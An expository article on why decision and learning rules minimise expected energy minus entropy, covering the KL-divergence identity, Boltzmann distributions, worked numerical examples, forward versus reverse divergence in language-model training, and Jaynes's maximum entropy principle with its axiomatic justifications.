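# Why minimise expected energy minus entropy? Readings of the KL objective

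## What are entropy, energy and divergence, and what is in dispute?

Minimising expected energy minus entropy is a rule for choosing a probability distribution over a set of options. Each option has a number called its energy, and the rule picks the distribution with the lowest average energy after subtracting entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. The quantity it minimises, free energy, comes from nineteenth-century physics. Statisticians now use it to fit models, economists to describe people who choose inconsistently, neuroscientists to describe perception, and computer scientists to train software agents. The rule can also be stated as choosing the distribution closest to some target, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Nobody disputes the simple algebra that connects the two forms, but people disagree about why anyone should want the entropy term.

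### Energy, entropy and divergence

Suppose three options, A, B and C, have utilities 2, 1 and 0. Utility is a number that measures how good an option is. Energy is the same number with its sign reversed, so the three energies are −2, −1 and 0, and lower energy is better. The word comes from physics, and "cost" would work as well. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Free Energy Minimization*, treat "energy" as another name for a loss function, the score that a statistician or an engineer tries to minimise.

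A probability distribution q gives each option a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The expected utility under q is the average utility, weighted by these probabilities. If q puts a half on A and a quarter each on B and C, the expected utility is 1.25.

The surprisal of an option is minus the logarithm of its probability. An option with probability one has surprisal zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats, so a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and a probability of one quarter has twice that, 1.39 nats. The logarithm is used because two heads in a row from a fair coin should be twice as surprising as one.

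Entropy is the average surprisal:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x)

The entropy of the distribution above is 1.04 nats. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest, at log 3 or about 1.10 nats, when all three options are equally likely. It depends only on the probabilities, not on how good or bad the options are.

The KL divergence compares two distributions:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

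Suppose someone expects the options to turn up with probabilities p, but they really turn up with probabilities q. The divergence D(q‖p) is how much more surprised this person is, on average, than someone who knows q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q can change its value. If q puts all its probability on A and p is uniform, D(q‖p) is log 3. If the two are swapped, the divergence is infinite, because B and C now turn up even though the person had ruled them out.

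### What the entropy term does to a choice

An agent that maximises expected utility takes A every time. Any probability it moves from A to B or C lowers expected utility, and nothing in the objective makes up for the loss.

Free energy changes the sum:

F(q) = Σ q(x) E(x) − H(q)/β

Minimising F is the same as maximising expected utility plus H(q)/β, where the inverse temperature β sets the weight of energy relative to entropy. If we start with all the probability on A and move a small amount ε to C, expected utility falls by 2ε. Entropy rises by roughly ε times its surprisal, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. So for small enough ε, the entropy gain divided by β exceeds the utility loss, however bad C is and however large β is. The best distribution therefore gives every option some probability, and better options more of it. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with probabilities proportional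 to exp(−βE), or about 67, 24 and 9 per cent for A, B and C when β is 1.

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, draw the same picture for three options and mark its two extremes. As β grows without limit, all the probability goes to the option with the lowest energy, and as β falls to zero, the distribution becomes uniform. The value of β means nothing by itself, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the choice unchanged. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, therefore calls claims about the right temperature vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

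Many applications start from a reference distribution p0 that is not uniform, such as a prior belief or a habitual way of acting. The penalty D(q‖p0)/β then replaces the entropy bonus. When p0 is uniform, the two versions differ only by a constant, so both lead to the same choice of q.

### Where the formula came from

The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed the name "free energy" in his 1882 paper *On the Thermodynamics of Chemical Processes*. The usual theory measured the forces driving a chemical reaction by the heat it gave off, but this could not explain why some reactions start by themselves and cool their surroundings. Because heat can only partly turn into work, Helmholtz divided a system's energy into a free part, which can turn into other forms of work without limit, and a bound part, which comes out only as heat. The free part is the total energy minus temperature times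 entropy, or F = E − TS in modern notation. At a constant temperature, a system left to itself can change only in the direction that lowers F.

Gottwald and Braun illustrate the idea with a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, their motion can drive a turbine. Only some of the same energy can do work when the molecules move randomly, because nobody knows each molecule's position or direction.

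In thermodynamics, the temperature is a physical property of the surroundings, and the entropy term reflects a limit on how much work anyone can extract, not a preference for disorder. When the formula is applied to decisions, a person must choose or estimate the weight 1/β, and the entropy term needs a different justification.

The formula has since spread to several other fields. On Gottwald and Braun's account, one route ran through statistics, where the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1957 for choosing the highest-entropy belief compatible with the evidence. The free energy of physics then became a special case of a general method of inference. Another route began in 1995, when Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues built the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns by lowering a free energy. Helmholtz had also held that perception relies on internal models of the world,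 but he never connected that theory with his thermodynamics. Economists used similar expressions to describe people with limited resources for thinking, or with limited trust in their own models. The neuroscientist Karl Friston based a general theory of the brain on free energy. In reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error from rewards, engineers add an entropy term to keep an agent exploring and to stop it from settling too firmly on estimates that may be biased.

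Jose and Simeone stress what these uses have in common, and mathematically they are right, because one minimisation problem covers all their cases and has one kind of solution. But the penalty serves a different purpose in each case. In learning from data, average loss on the training examples plus a KL term gives, up to a remainder, an upper limit on the expected loss on new examples, so the penalty guards against fitting noise. In a step-by-step optimisation method, the KL term keeps each new distribution close to the one before it. Neither reason for using the penalty supports the other. Gottwald and Braun place more emphasis on such differences. They separate two notions of free energy and attribute the shared name mainly to the resemblance both bear to Helmholtz's formula.

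### Belief, prediction and policy

Much of the confusion arises because the formulas can look identical whether q is a belief about the world, a prediction of what somebody will do, or a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Gottwald and Braun give the example of a farmer who uses last year's crop yields to infer the quality of a field's soil. Here q is a belief about the soil quality, and the energy of each possible quality is minus the logarithm of the joint probability of that quality and those yields. With β at 1, the distribution that minimises free energy is exactly the one that Bayes' rule gives. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about perception, that whatever method the brain uses, getting close to the Bayesian answer means minimising free energy. The entropy term doesn't distort the farmer's belief, which is spread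 out only as far as the evidence leaves the matter open. Gottwald and Braun add that no trade-off between energy and entropy motivates the formula in this setting. The entropy appears when one writes out the error between q and the Bayesian answer, and other measures of error would have their minimum at the same place.

Now suppose an economist wants to forecast whether the farmer will fertilise the field, so q is a prediction. A good forecast will usually spread probability over several actions, because people who face the same problem twice often decide differently. The forecast must also be spread out if the farmer always does what is best for the farm but the economist cannot see everything that makes it best. If the unseen part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the forecast is exactly Boltzmann, a long-standing result that Pitis reviews. The entropy-regularised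 formula then fits the data even though the farmer always chooses the best option.

When q is the farmer's own policy, entropy means that the farmer sometimes deliberately takes the worse action. Uncertainty about the soil does not by itself justify this, since a farmer who thinks the soil is 70 per cent likely to be poor may still do best to fertilise every time. Similarly, a good forecast of what other farmers will do does not show that the farmer should imitate them. Pitis distinguishes describing choices from prescribing them. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his axioms of choice in 1959 to model what humans do, while Pitis uses similar axioms to constrain what an agent should do. Some theories deliberately combine the two. Active inference, the theory of action that grew out of Friston's work, treats selecting an action as a problem of inference. Such a theory needs an argument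 for moving from what the agent believes or expects to what it ought to do.

### The question in dispute

The objective is hardest to justify when the distribution is a policy. The dispute is over why an agent that could choose the option with the highest utility should give up any utility for entropy. In the example with β = 1, the Boltzmann policy has an average utility of 1.58, while the best option has a utility of 2.

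In the standard theory of rational choice, the Independence axiom, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, implies that a lottery is worth exactly the weighted average of its prizes. An agent that adds a bonus for entropy values the lottery above that average. Pitis starts from this conflict and notes that when an agent can fully observe its situation, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness.

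Some familiar reasons to randomise do not resolve the conflict. An agent may try B now and then to check its estimate of B, or it may be unable to tell two situations apart and do better by varying what it does. Both are ways of getting more utility in the long run, so expected utility can already account for them. As Pitis points out, neither exploration nor partial observability determines the entropy bonus or the size of β, and other convex penalties would also give a workable theory. A complete defence would have to explain why the agent should spread its choices at all, why entropy is the right measure of spread, and how much weight entropy should have.

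Defenders of the entropy term have offered several answers:

- A distribution should assume nothing beyond what is known, and the distribution of highest entropy assumes the least.
- The term is a form of Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest account that fits; *Why maximize entropy?*, a mathematical note, finds this attitude behind the advice to assume as little as possible.
- The agent's aim is to match a target distribution, and an agent that always took the best option would miss the target.
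- Deliberation is costly, and moving from a default to a sharply focused choice takes more of it.
- The agent's model of the world may be wrong, and the term makes the agent cautious about relying on it.
- The utilities themselves may be wrong, so that the option with the highest score is not really the best.
- Reasonable axioms about how choices should hang together leave no other formula standing.

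## How does divergence from a target become expected energy minus entropy?

These answers are all reasons to minimise the same objective, which a few lines of algebra convert from a free energy into a divergence from a target. The algebra also shows the unique best distribution and exactly how much worse every other distribution is.

### The derivation

Take the energy E(x) of each option and an inverse temperature β above zero. The number exp(−βE(x)) is positive for every option, and larger for options with lower energy. These numbers do not usually add up to 1, so divide each of them by their total, Z. The result is the target distribution p*:

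p*(x) = exp(−βE(x))/Z, where Z = Σ exp(−βE(x))

Physicists call Z the partition function. Taking logarithms gives

log p*(x) = −βE(x) − log Z

The divergence D(q‖p*) is the average under q of log q(x) − log p*(x). Substituting the line above gives

D(q‖p*) = Σ q(x) log q(x) + β Σ q(x) E(x) + log Z

The first sum is minus the entropy of q. The second is the expected energy, or ⟨E⟩ for short. The last term, log Z, is the same number for every option, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Hence

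D(q‖p*) = β⟨E⟩ − H(q) + log Z

Since the free energy F(q) is ⟨E⟩ − H(q)/β, the right-hand side equals βF(q) + log Z. Z depends on the energies and on β, but not on q, so any change in q that lowers the free energy lowers the divergence by β times as much, and the same q minimises both.

Gottwald and Braun describe minimising free energy as an indirect way of dividing by Z. One adjusts q until it has the same shape as exp(−βE), instead of rescaling exp(−βE) so that it adds up to 1. This is useful when Z has too many terms to add up. A problem with a hundred yes-or-no variables, for example, has about 10^30 combinations. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that ⟨E⟩ − H(q) never involves Z, and that a computer can estimate it from samples of q. One can therefore look for the distribution closest to a target even when nobody can calculate the target's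 probabilities.

### Why there is exactly one best distribution

The proof needs one fact about logarithms: log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, and equals it only at t = 1. Apply this to the ratio p*(x)/q(x), adding up only over options to which q gives some probability:

−D(q‖p*) = Σ q(x) log(p*(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) (p*(x)/q(x) − 1) = Σ p*(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0

The last step holds because q adds up to 1 over these options, while p* adds up to at most 1. So the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if every ratio equals 1, which means that q and p* agree wherever q is positive. Their probabilities over those options then add up to 1, so both are zero everywhere else.

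Now put this into the identity, writing it in terms of utility:

⟨U⟩ + H(q)/β = (1/β) log Z − D(q‖p*)/β

The first term on the right is fixed and the second can only reduce the total, so the maximum of expected utility plus H/β is (1/β) log Z. Only the Boltzmann distribution attains this maximum.

Textbooks more often set the derivatives of the objective to zero. That gives the Boltzmann distribution as a candidate, but showing that it is optimal takes a further argument. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, relies on the objective being strictly concave, so that it has a single peak. Using the divergence requires no calculus and also shows how far every other distribution falls short of the optimum, which is its divergence from p* divided by β.

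### The example in numbers

With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Their total Z is 11.107, and log Z is 2.408. Dividing each exponential by Z gives the Boltzmann probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table compares this distribution with some others.

| Distribution over A, B, C | Expected utility | Entropy | Sum | Shortfall, equal to D(q‖p*) |
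|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 | 0 |
| A half, B and C a quarter each | 1.250 | 1.040 | 2.290 | 0.118 |
| Uniform | 1.000 | 1.099 | 2.099 | 0.309 |
| Always A | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.408 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.408 |

In the "always A" row, q puts all its probability on A, so its divergence from p* is the surprisal of A under p*, −log 0.665 = 0.408.

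At the optimum p*, utility plus surprisal is 2.408 for every option (2 + 0.408 for A, 1 + 1.408 for B and 0 + 2.408 for C), so a small transfer of probability from one option to another gains nothing. Under any other full-support distribution, the three sums are not all equal, and moving a little probability towards the option with the highest sum increases expected utility plus entropy.

At β = 1, choosing uniformly at random scores higher than always taking the best option, A. The uniform choice gives up one unit of utility for an entropy bonus of 1.099/β, so always choosing A scores higher once β exceeds 1.099. The Boltzmann distribution for that β still beats both.

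Every sum in the table is also a lower bound on log Z. Dai and Du point out that searching for the best q therefore yields an estimate of log Z as a by-product, and that the estimate is exact only when q equals p*.

### Large and small β

The ratio of two Boltzmann probabilities depends only on the difference in utility:

p*(A)/p*(B) = exp(β(U(A) − U(B)))

When β is 1 in the example, A is e (about 2.7) times as likely as B. When β is 10, A is about 22,000 times as likely as B and has a probability of 99.995 per cent, while C has a probability of about two in a billion. When β is 0.1, the three probabilities are 37, 33 and 30 per cent, which is close to uniform. If two options tie for the highest utility, the probability splits evenly between them as β grows without limit, so a very large β does not always produce a definite choice.

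With n options, the best attainable value, (1/β) log Z, lies between the highest utility and the highest utility plus (log n)/β. In the example it is 2.000005 at β = 10 but 12.02 at β = 0.1, although no option has a utility above 2. Of that 12.02, 10.95 is entropy bonus. The value grows without limit as β approaches zero, so it is not a payoff anyone could receive.

### Starting from a reference distribution

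The version with a reference distribution p0 removes this oddity. The target becomes

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x))/Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) exp(βU(x))

and the same steps as before lead to

⟨U⟩ − D(q‖p0)/β = (1/β) log Z − D(q‖p*)/β

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, state this identity for training language models, where p0 is the model before this stage of training and U is a reward for good output. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) makes the link with physics explicit by treating the reward as negative energy. If p0 is instead a prior belief, U is the logarithm of the data's probability under each hypothesis, and β is 1, then statisticians call the two terms on the left accuracy and complexity. The Occam's razor defence relies on this split.

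When p0 is uniform over n options, D(q‖p0) = log n − H(q), so the choice is the same as with plain entropy, but the best value is lower by (log n)/β. In the example, it falls from 2.408 to 1.309 at β = 1. It now tends to 1, the average utility under the uniform distribution, as β approaches zero, and to 2 as β grows. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive these limits for any p0 and interpret the value as a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff the agent would accept in place of the choice.

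An uneven p0 can change the choice greatly. Suppose the agent habitually takes C 80 per cent of the time, and A and B 10 per cent each. At β = 1 the best distribution is 41 per cent A, 15 per cent B and 44 per cent C, so C is still the most likely option even though it is the worst. At β = 2, A rises to 78 per cent. An option with no probability under p0 stays at zero however good it is, because giving it any probability makes the penalty infinite.

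We can also absorb the reference distribution into the utilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the fact that −D(q‖p0) equals H(q) plus the average of log p0(x) under q. The penalised objective is therefore the plain entropy objective with a new utility, U(x) + log p0(x)/β. For the agent with the habit, the new utilities of A and C at β = 1 are −0.30 and −0.22, which explains why C stays slightly ahead. Someone who sees only the final distribution cannot tell whether the agent likes C or is merely used to it. Observing the same agent at several values of β would distinguish the two, because only the effect of utility grows with β.

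The KL penalty has this structure, but penalties in general do not. Jose and Simeone also give the solution when the penalty is half the squared distance between q and p0. With that penalty, a uniform p0 and β = 1, the agent in the example takes A every time. So a penalty for departing from p0 does not by itself make an agent give every option some probability.

### Reading the identity backwards

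So far the energies came first and the target followed. The derivation works equally well in the other direction. Take any distribution p that gives every option some probability, and define

E(x) = −(1/β) log p(x) + c

where c is any constant. The Boltzmann distribution for these energies is p itself. If someone wants to choose A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, then at β = 1 the energies 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 make that the best distribution. Adding the same constant to all of them changes Z but not the choice. The best attainable value does move with the constant, so it means nothing until someone fixes the zero of the utility scale.

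Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use this construction to design a reward. Given a reference distribution and a desired one, they set the reward to (1/β) log(desired/reference). The reward is positive for options that are rarer in the reference than desired, and negative for those that are more common. At β = 1, turning the habit of 10, 10 and 80 per cent into 50, 30 and 20 per cent requires rewards of 1.61, 1.10 and −1.39. Z is then exactly 1, and the best distribution is the desired one.

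So we can't tell from the algebra whether the target or the utilities are fundamental. If an agent's target was derived from its utilities and a choice of β, saying that it wants to match the target gives no new reason for the entropy term. If its utilities were instead derived from a target, saying that it trades utility against entropy only redescribes that target. The same holds when x is a whole sequence of actions, although it is harder to choose a suitable target in that case.

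The two readings differ when circumstances change. If the payoff of C rises by one unit, someone who started from utilities can work out the new policy at once. At β = 1, the odds of C against A rise by a factor of e. But a person who started from a target has to decide again whether the target should change. The energies therefore add information beyond the target only if they can be measured independently, for example as money or physical work.

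A target that rules an option out, such as "always A", has no finite energies behind it.

### Swapping the two distributions

The entropy of q appears in the derivation because q comes first in D(q‖p*). Swapping the two distributions gives

D(p*‖q) = −H(p*) − Σ p*(x) log q(x)

The entropy here is the target's, which is fixed. Only the last term depends on q, and it is the average surprisal that q assigns to options drawn from the target. The objective contains no expected energy under q and no reward for spreading q out. Whether an objective that "minimises KL divergence" contains an entropy bonus therefore depends on the order of the arguments. Machine-learning papers usually call D(q‖p*) the reverse divergence and D(p*‖q) the forward one.

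In the example, "always A" has a reverse divergence of 0.408 from p*, and its forward divergence is infinite because it rules out B and C. For the uniform distribution, the reverse divergence is 0.309 and the forward divergence is 0.266. Estimating the reverse divergence, up to the constant log Z, requires samples from q and a way to compute energies, while minimising the forward divergence requires samples from the target and amounts to fitting q to data by maximum likelihood.

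If q may be any distribution and p* has full support, both directions of the divergence have their minimum at p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers language models whose answers are either valid or invalid. A natural target is the original model's distribution restricted to valid answers, which gives invalid answers zero probability. But a standard language model gives every possible answer some probability, so its reverse divergence from this target is always infinite. The forward divergence remains usable. The entropy-regularised objective can only approach such a target as β grows.

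GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn that replacing the penalty D(q‖p0) with D(p0‖q) changes the target itself, rather than producing a forward divergence from p*. Setting the derivatives to zero gives probabilities proportional to p0(x)/(λ − U(x)), where the constant λ makes them add up to 1. For the example with a uniform p0 and β = 1, they are about 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, which makes C noticeably more likely than under the Boltzmann distribution.

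Comparisons of the two directions can mislead when the target changes as well. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a model that has learned an old task and then trains on a new one, with each task represented by a separate bell-shaped cluster. They prove that minimising the forward divergence drives the old cluster's weight to zero when the target is the new cluster alone, while minimising the reverse divergence recovers the correct mixture when the target includes both clusters. When they add a share of old examples to the training data, the forward method gives the old cluster exactly that share of the weight, so the loss of the old task in this model comes from the missing data rather than from the direction.

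### Entropy of a continuous quantity

For a quantity such as speed or time, q(x) is a density, and the sum in the definition of entropy becomes an integral:

H(q) = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx

The entropy depends on how one measures x. Suppose a journey takes between one and two hours. A uniform distribution over journey times has an entropy of 0 if the unit is hours, 4.09 if it is minutes and −3.18 if it is days. Changing units adds the same constant to every distribution's entropy, so it does not affect which distribution is best.

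Switching from time to speed changes the recommended policy, even though the journey and the utilities stay the same. If every speed is equally good, only the entropy term matters. Maximising entropy over speeds gives a uniform distribution over speeds, with a two-thirds chance of driving faster than 40 km/h. Maximising entropy over journey times gives a uniform distribution over times. Driving at 40 km/h takes an hour and a half, and the chance of driving faster than that is now one half.

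The KL divergence does not have this problem, because changing from time to speed multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in their ratio. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) defines the divergence using only the two distributions, but its definition of entropy also needs a standard measure of length, area or volume. Maximising the entropy of a speed means minimising divergence from a uniform reference measure over speeds. Anyone who uses plain entropy has therefore implicitly chosen a reference measure, and needs a reason for that choice.

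The issue survives when an objective contains both terms. *FERPO* (2026), a method for training agents whose actions vary continuously, combines an entropy bonus of weight τ with a KL penalty of weight λ for departing from an earlier policy μ. It proves that there is a unique best policy by the same argument from the non-negativity of the divergence. That policy is proportional to

μ(a)^(λ/(τ+λ)) exp(Q(a)/(τ+λ))

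where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a. If τ is zero, the policy is the same in any coordinates. If τ is positive, it depends on how the designer describes the actions, for example on whether a robot controls the speed of a wheel or the logarithm of the speed.

Separate options raise a similar question, because plain entropy counts each item on the list once. If the example listed B twice, the total probability of choosing B at β = 1 would rise from 24 to 39 per cent. A reference distribution that divides B's share between the two entries prevents this.

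### When q cannot equal the target

The proof that p* is the best choice assumes that q can be any distribution. With many variables, people usually restrict q to a family they can compute with, such as distributions in which the variables are independent. The best q in such a family can be far from the target.

Suppose two ten-sided dice always show the same number, with all ten numbers equally likely, but the dice must be independent under q. If q gives some probability to both 3 and 7 on each die, it also gives some to the pair (3, 7), which never occurs, so D(q‖p*) is infinite. The divergence is finite only if q puts all its probability on one matching pair, such as two threes. It is then log 10, or 2.30, and q gives zero probability to the other nine matching pairs, which hold 90 per cent of the target's probability. In the forward direction, D(p*‖q), the best independent q makes all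 hundred pairs equally likely. The divergence is again 2.30, but q now puts 90 per cent of its probability on pairs that never occur.

Sheng and colleagues prove a general version. Their target is a mixture of two clusters, and q must treat the coordinates as independent. If the clusters are far enough apart along two of the coordinates, every best q puts nearly all its probability near one of them. When the separation is complete, ignoring the other cluster adds only −log w to the divergence, where w is the weight of the cluster that q keeps, so dropping a cluster that holds a tenth of the target adds just 0.11 nats. The outcome is also unstable, because if q can match either cluster exactly, the best q jumps from one to the other as a cluster's weight passes one half. In their trial with two equal, well-separated clusters, the starting point of the search determined which one it found.

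Their remedy is to let the method rotate the coordinate axes. In the simplest case, turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the target's coordinates independent, so q can match the target exactly. The objective is unchanged, so the restriction on q caused the failure. But restrictions may not explain every case. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) found the same collapse with much more flexible families, including mixtures of bell curves, and looked for remedies in the search's starting point and the parameterisation of q.

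Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the divergence contributes to the loss of variety in trained language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss to the reverse direction when the model cannot represent the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target itself often lacks variety, so a model that matched it perfectly would too. They can both be right, since they describe different cases. When q can equal p*, both directions have the same optimum, and its variety depends only on p*.

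GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why it may be narrow. First, developers often set the weight of the penalty very low, such as 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. A difference in reward of just 0.01 then makes one answer 22,000 times as likely as another that was equally common before training. Second, two answers that earn the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities as under p0, whatever the value of β, so an answer that started out much rarer than the other stays much rarer.

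Their solution uses the equivalence of targets and energies. Two answers are equally likely under p* when U(x) + log p0(x)/β is the same for both, so they raise the reward of good answers that p0 makes rare until the sums are equal. In their experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, this change in reward increased variety without reducing quality.

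## Does entropy belong there because we should assume no more than we know?

The algebra takes β as given, so it doesn't explain why we should subtract entropy or how much to subtract. Edwin Jaynes offered an answer to both questions in 1957 with his principle of maximum entropy. When we must assign probabilities but know too little to determine them, the principle selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with what we know. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, which introduced the principle, Jaynes called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

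Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, wanted to make probabilities objective. He held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and he rejected the view that personal opinion may decide what the information leaves open. The maximum-entropy rule needs information that he called testable, meaning that one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable. His example of untestable information is a report that someone named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100.

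### How a constraint produces β

Suppose a person knows only that the expected energy ⟨E⟩ equals some number ε. Many distributions have that average. To find the one with the greatest entropy, attach a price β to the constraint and look for the peak of

H(q) − β(⟨E⟩ − ε)

To maximise the entropy H(q) with expected energy fixed at ε, we can maximise H(q) − β(⟨E⟩ − ε) for a suitable Lagrange multiplier β. Since βε is constant, for positive β this is the same as minimising the free energy, ⟨E⟩ − H(q)/β.

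The identity from the previous section confirms the answer without calculus. For every q that satisfies the constraint,

H(q) = βε + log Z − D(q‖p*)

where p* is the Boltzmann distribution for that β. Only the last term varies with q. If we tune β until p* itself has average energy ε, then p* has the highest entropy of all the distributions that satisfy the constraint. As Gottwald and Braun explain, one has to choose β afterwards to make the constraint hold. When the starting point is an uneven reference distribution p0, the same steps minimise D(q‖p0) instead.

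On this reading, the known average utility determines the weight of entropy. Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. If all we know is that the average utility is 1.5, β has to be 0.83, and the probabilities are 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent. An average of 1.9 requires a β of 2.38. The uniform distribution already gives an average of 1, so at that value β is zero and the constraint has no effect. Below 1, β is negative. A maximum-entropy distribution still exists, but it favours the worse options and does not minimise expected energy minus entropy with any positive weight. Jaynes's principle therefore leads to the free energy objective only when the known average is better than random choice would produce.

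### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes's best-known illustration is a die that has averaged 4.5 dots over many rolls, where a fair die would average 3.5. Knowing only this, what probability should we assign to each face on the next roll?

If we treat the number of dots as the utility, the probabilities are proportional to exp(βi) for face i. The average is 4.5 when β is 0.371, which makes each face 1.45 times as likely as the face with one fewer dot. The table compares this distribution with two others that have the same average.

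| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Only 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |

Anyone who adopts the bottom row assumes much that the average does not support, such as that a six never comes up. It is much harder to find an unsupported assumption in the middle row, where the probabilities rise by equal steps and the entropy is only slightly lower than in the top row. The advice to assume no more than we know rules out the bottom row, but it does not explain why entropy should decide between two cautious answers.

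### Counting the ways

In 1962, Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes an argument that doesn't start from any notion of ignorance. In Gottwald and Braun's version, someone throws N balls at random into equally likely buckets, one for each face, and takes the share of balls in each bucket as that face's probability. If the result violates the constraint, the person discards it and starts again. The aim is to find the most common result among those that satisfy the constraint.

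The number of ways to get N₁ balls in the first bucket, N₂ in the second and so on is

W = N!/(N₁! N₂! … N₆!)

With six balls there are 720 ways to put one in each bucket and only one way to put them all in the last. For large N, Stirling's approximation replaces log N! with N log N − N. Substituting it for each factorial gives

log W ≈ N log N − Σ Nᵢ log Nᵢ = −N Σ (Nᵢ/N) log(Nᵢ/N) = N·H

So W grows as exp(N·H), and the most common surviving result is the one with the greatest entropy. When N is large, a small difference in entropy makes an enormous difference in W. The top two rows of the table differ by 0.018 nats, but with 1,000 balls there are tens of millions of times as many ways to produce the top row as the second.

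Jaynes gave the same count for repeated experiments, with rolls in place of balls. He noted that the maximum-entropy prediction is overwhelmingly likely to come true only if the observer has included every constraint that operates in the experiment. If one observer knows two averages and another knows a third as well, their maximum-entropy distributions will usually differ, and the experiment cannot match both. Jaynes valued failed predictions because they can reveal a missing constraint. By 1900, the physicist J. Willard Gibbs's maximum-entropy calculations were giving the wrong heat capacities for real materials. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory.

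The count also depends on treating every sequence of rolls as equally likely, as if the die were fair. But the probability that a fair die averages 4.5 or more over 1,000 rolls is below one in 10⁷⁷. Anyone who saw such an average would conclude that the die was loaded, and would no longer have a reason to count all sequences equally. A Bayesian who starts from probabilities for the different ways a die might be loaded can reach another answer. Frieden's *Dice, entropy, and likelihood* (1985) gave two Bayesian solutions to Jaynes's problem that "depart radically" from the maximum-entropy one, and argued that they were much more probable. Neapolitan and Jiang later proposed a different kind of example against the principle, and *On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle* replied that results in information theory favour the maximum-entropy answer to it.

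The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the counting argument in his notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), but he sees no general logic of inference behind maximum entropy. If we draw very large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those with the right averages, their empirical distributions will almost certainly lie close to the maximum-entropy distribution. Maximum entropy works in this case because it approximates an exact probability calculation.

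He says much the same about its success in physics. When a small system exchanges energy with a very large environment, the probability that the system is in state x is proportional to the number of environment states that bring the total energy to its fixed value. The logarithm of that number is the environment's entropy at energy (total − E(x)). Since E(x) is tiny compared with the total, this entropy falls almost linearly as E(x) rises, so the probability is proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where β is the slope. Ignorance enters this derivation only through Boltzmann's assumption that all microscopic states of the whole are equally probable. The accuracy of thermodynamics is therefore weak evidence that assuming no more than we know requires maximum entropy in other fields.

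### The Shore and Johnson axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to derive the principle from consistency alone. If there are two correct ways to set up a problem, they argued, a sound rule of inference should give the same answer both ways. Their original list has four axioms, which *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) restates. For problems with separate outcomes, Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, and Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, use a list of five:

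- Uniqueness. The same information always leads to one answer.
- Invariance. Renumbering the faces of a die makes no difference, provided that we renumber the constraints too. For continuous quantities, the axiom covers changes of coordinates, such as switching from time to speed.
- Subset independence. If a report concerns only how the even faces compare with one another, we may revise the probabilities within the even faces or revise the whole distribution, and both methods agree.
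- System independence. If we have one report about a red die and another about a blue die, we may treat the dice separately or together.
- Maximality. With no information at all, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Jizba and Korbel work out which rules each axiom excludes. Uniqueness, invariance and subset independence together imply that the rule maximises a sum with one term per option, Σ g(q(x)), or something equivalent. System independence requires each term to be a power of the probability, q(x)^α, and maximality requires α to be positive. That leaves a family of rules, one for each positive α, with ordinary entropy as the case α = 1. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink had already found this family in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), where he argued that the proofs of uniqueness either contain errors or rest on unreasonably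 strong assumptions.

The middle row of the die table comes from this family, with α = 2. The rule then minimises the sum of the squared probabilities, which puts the probabilities on a straight line.

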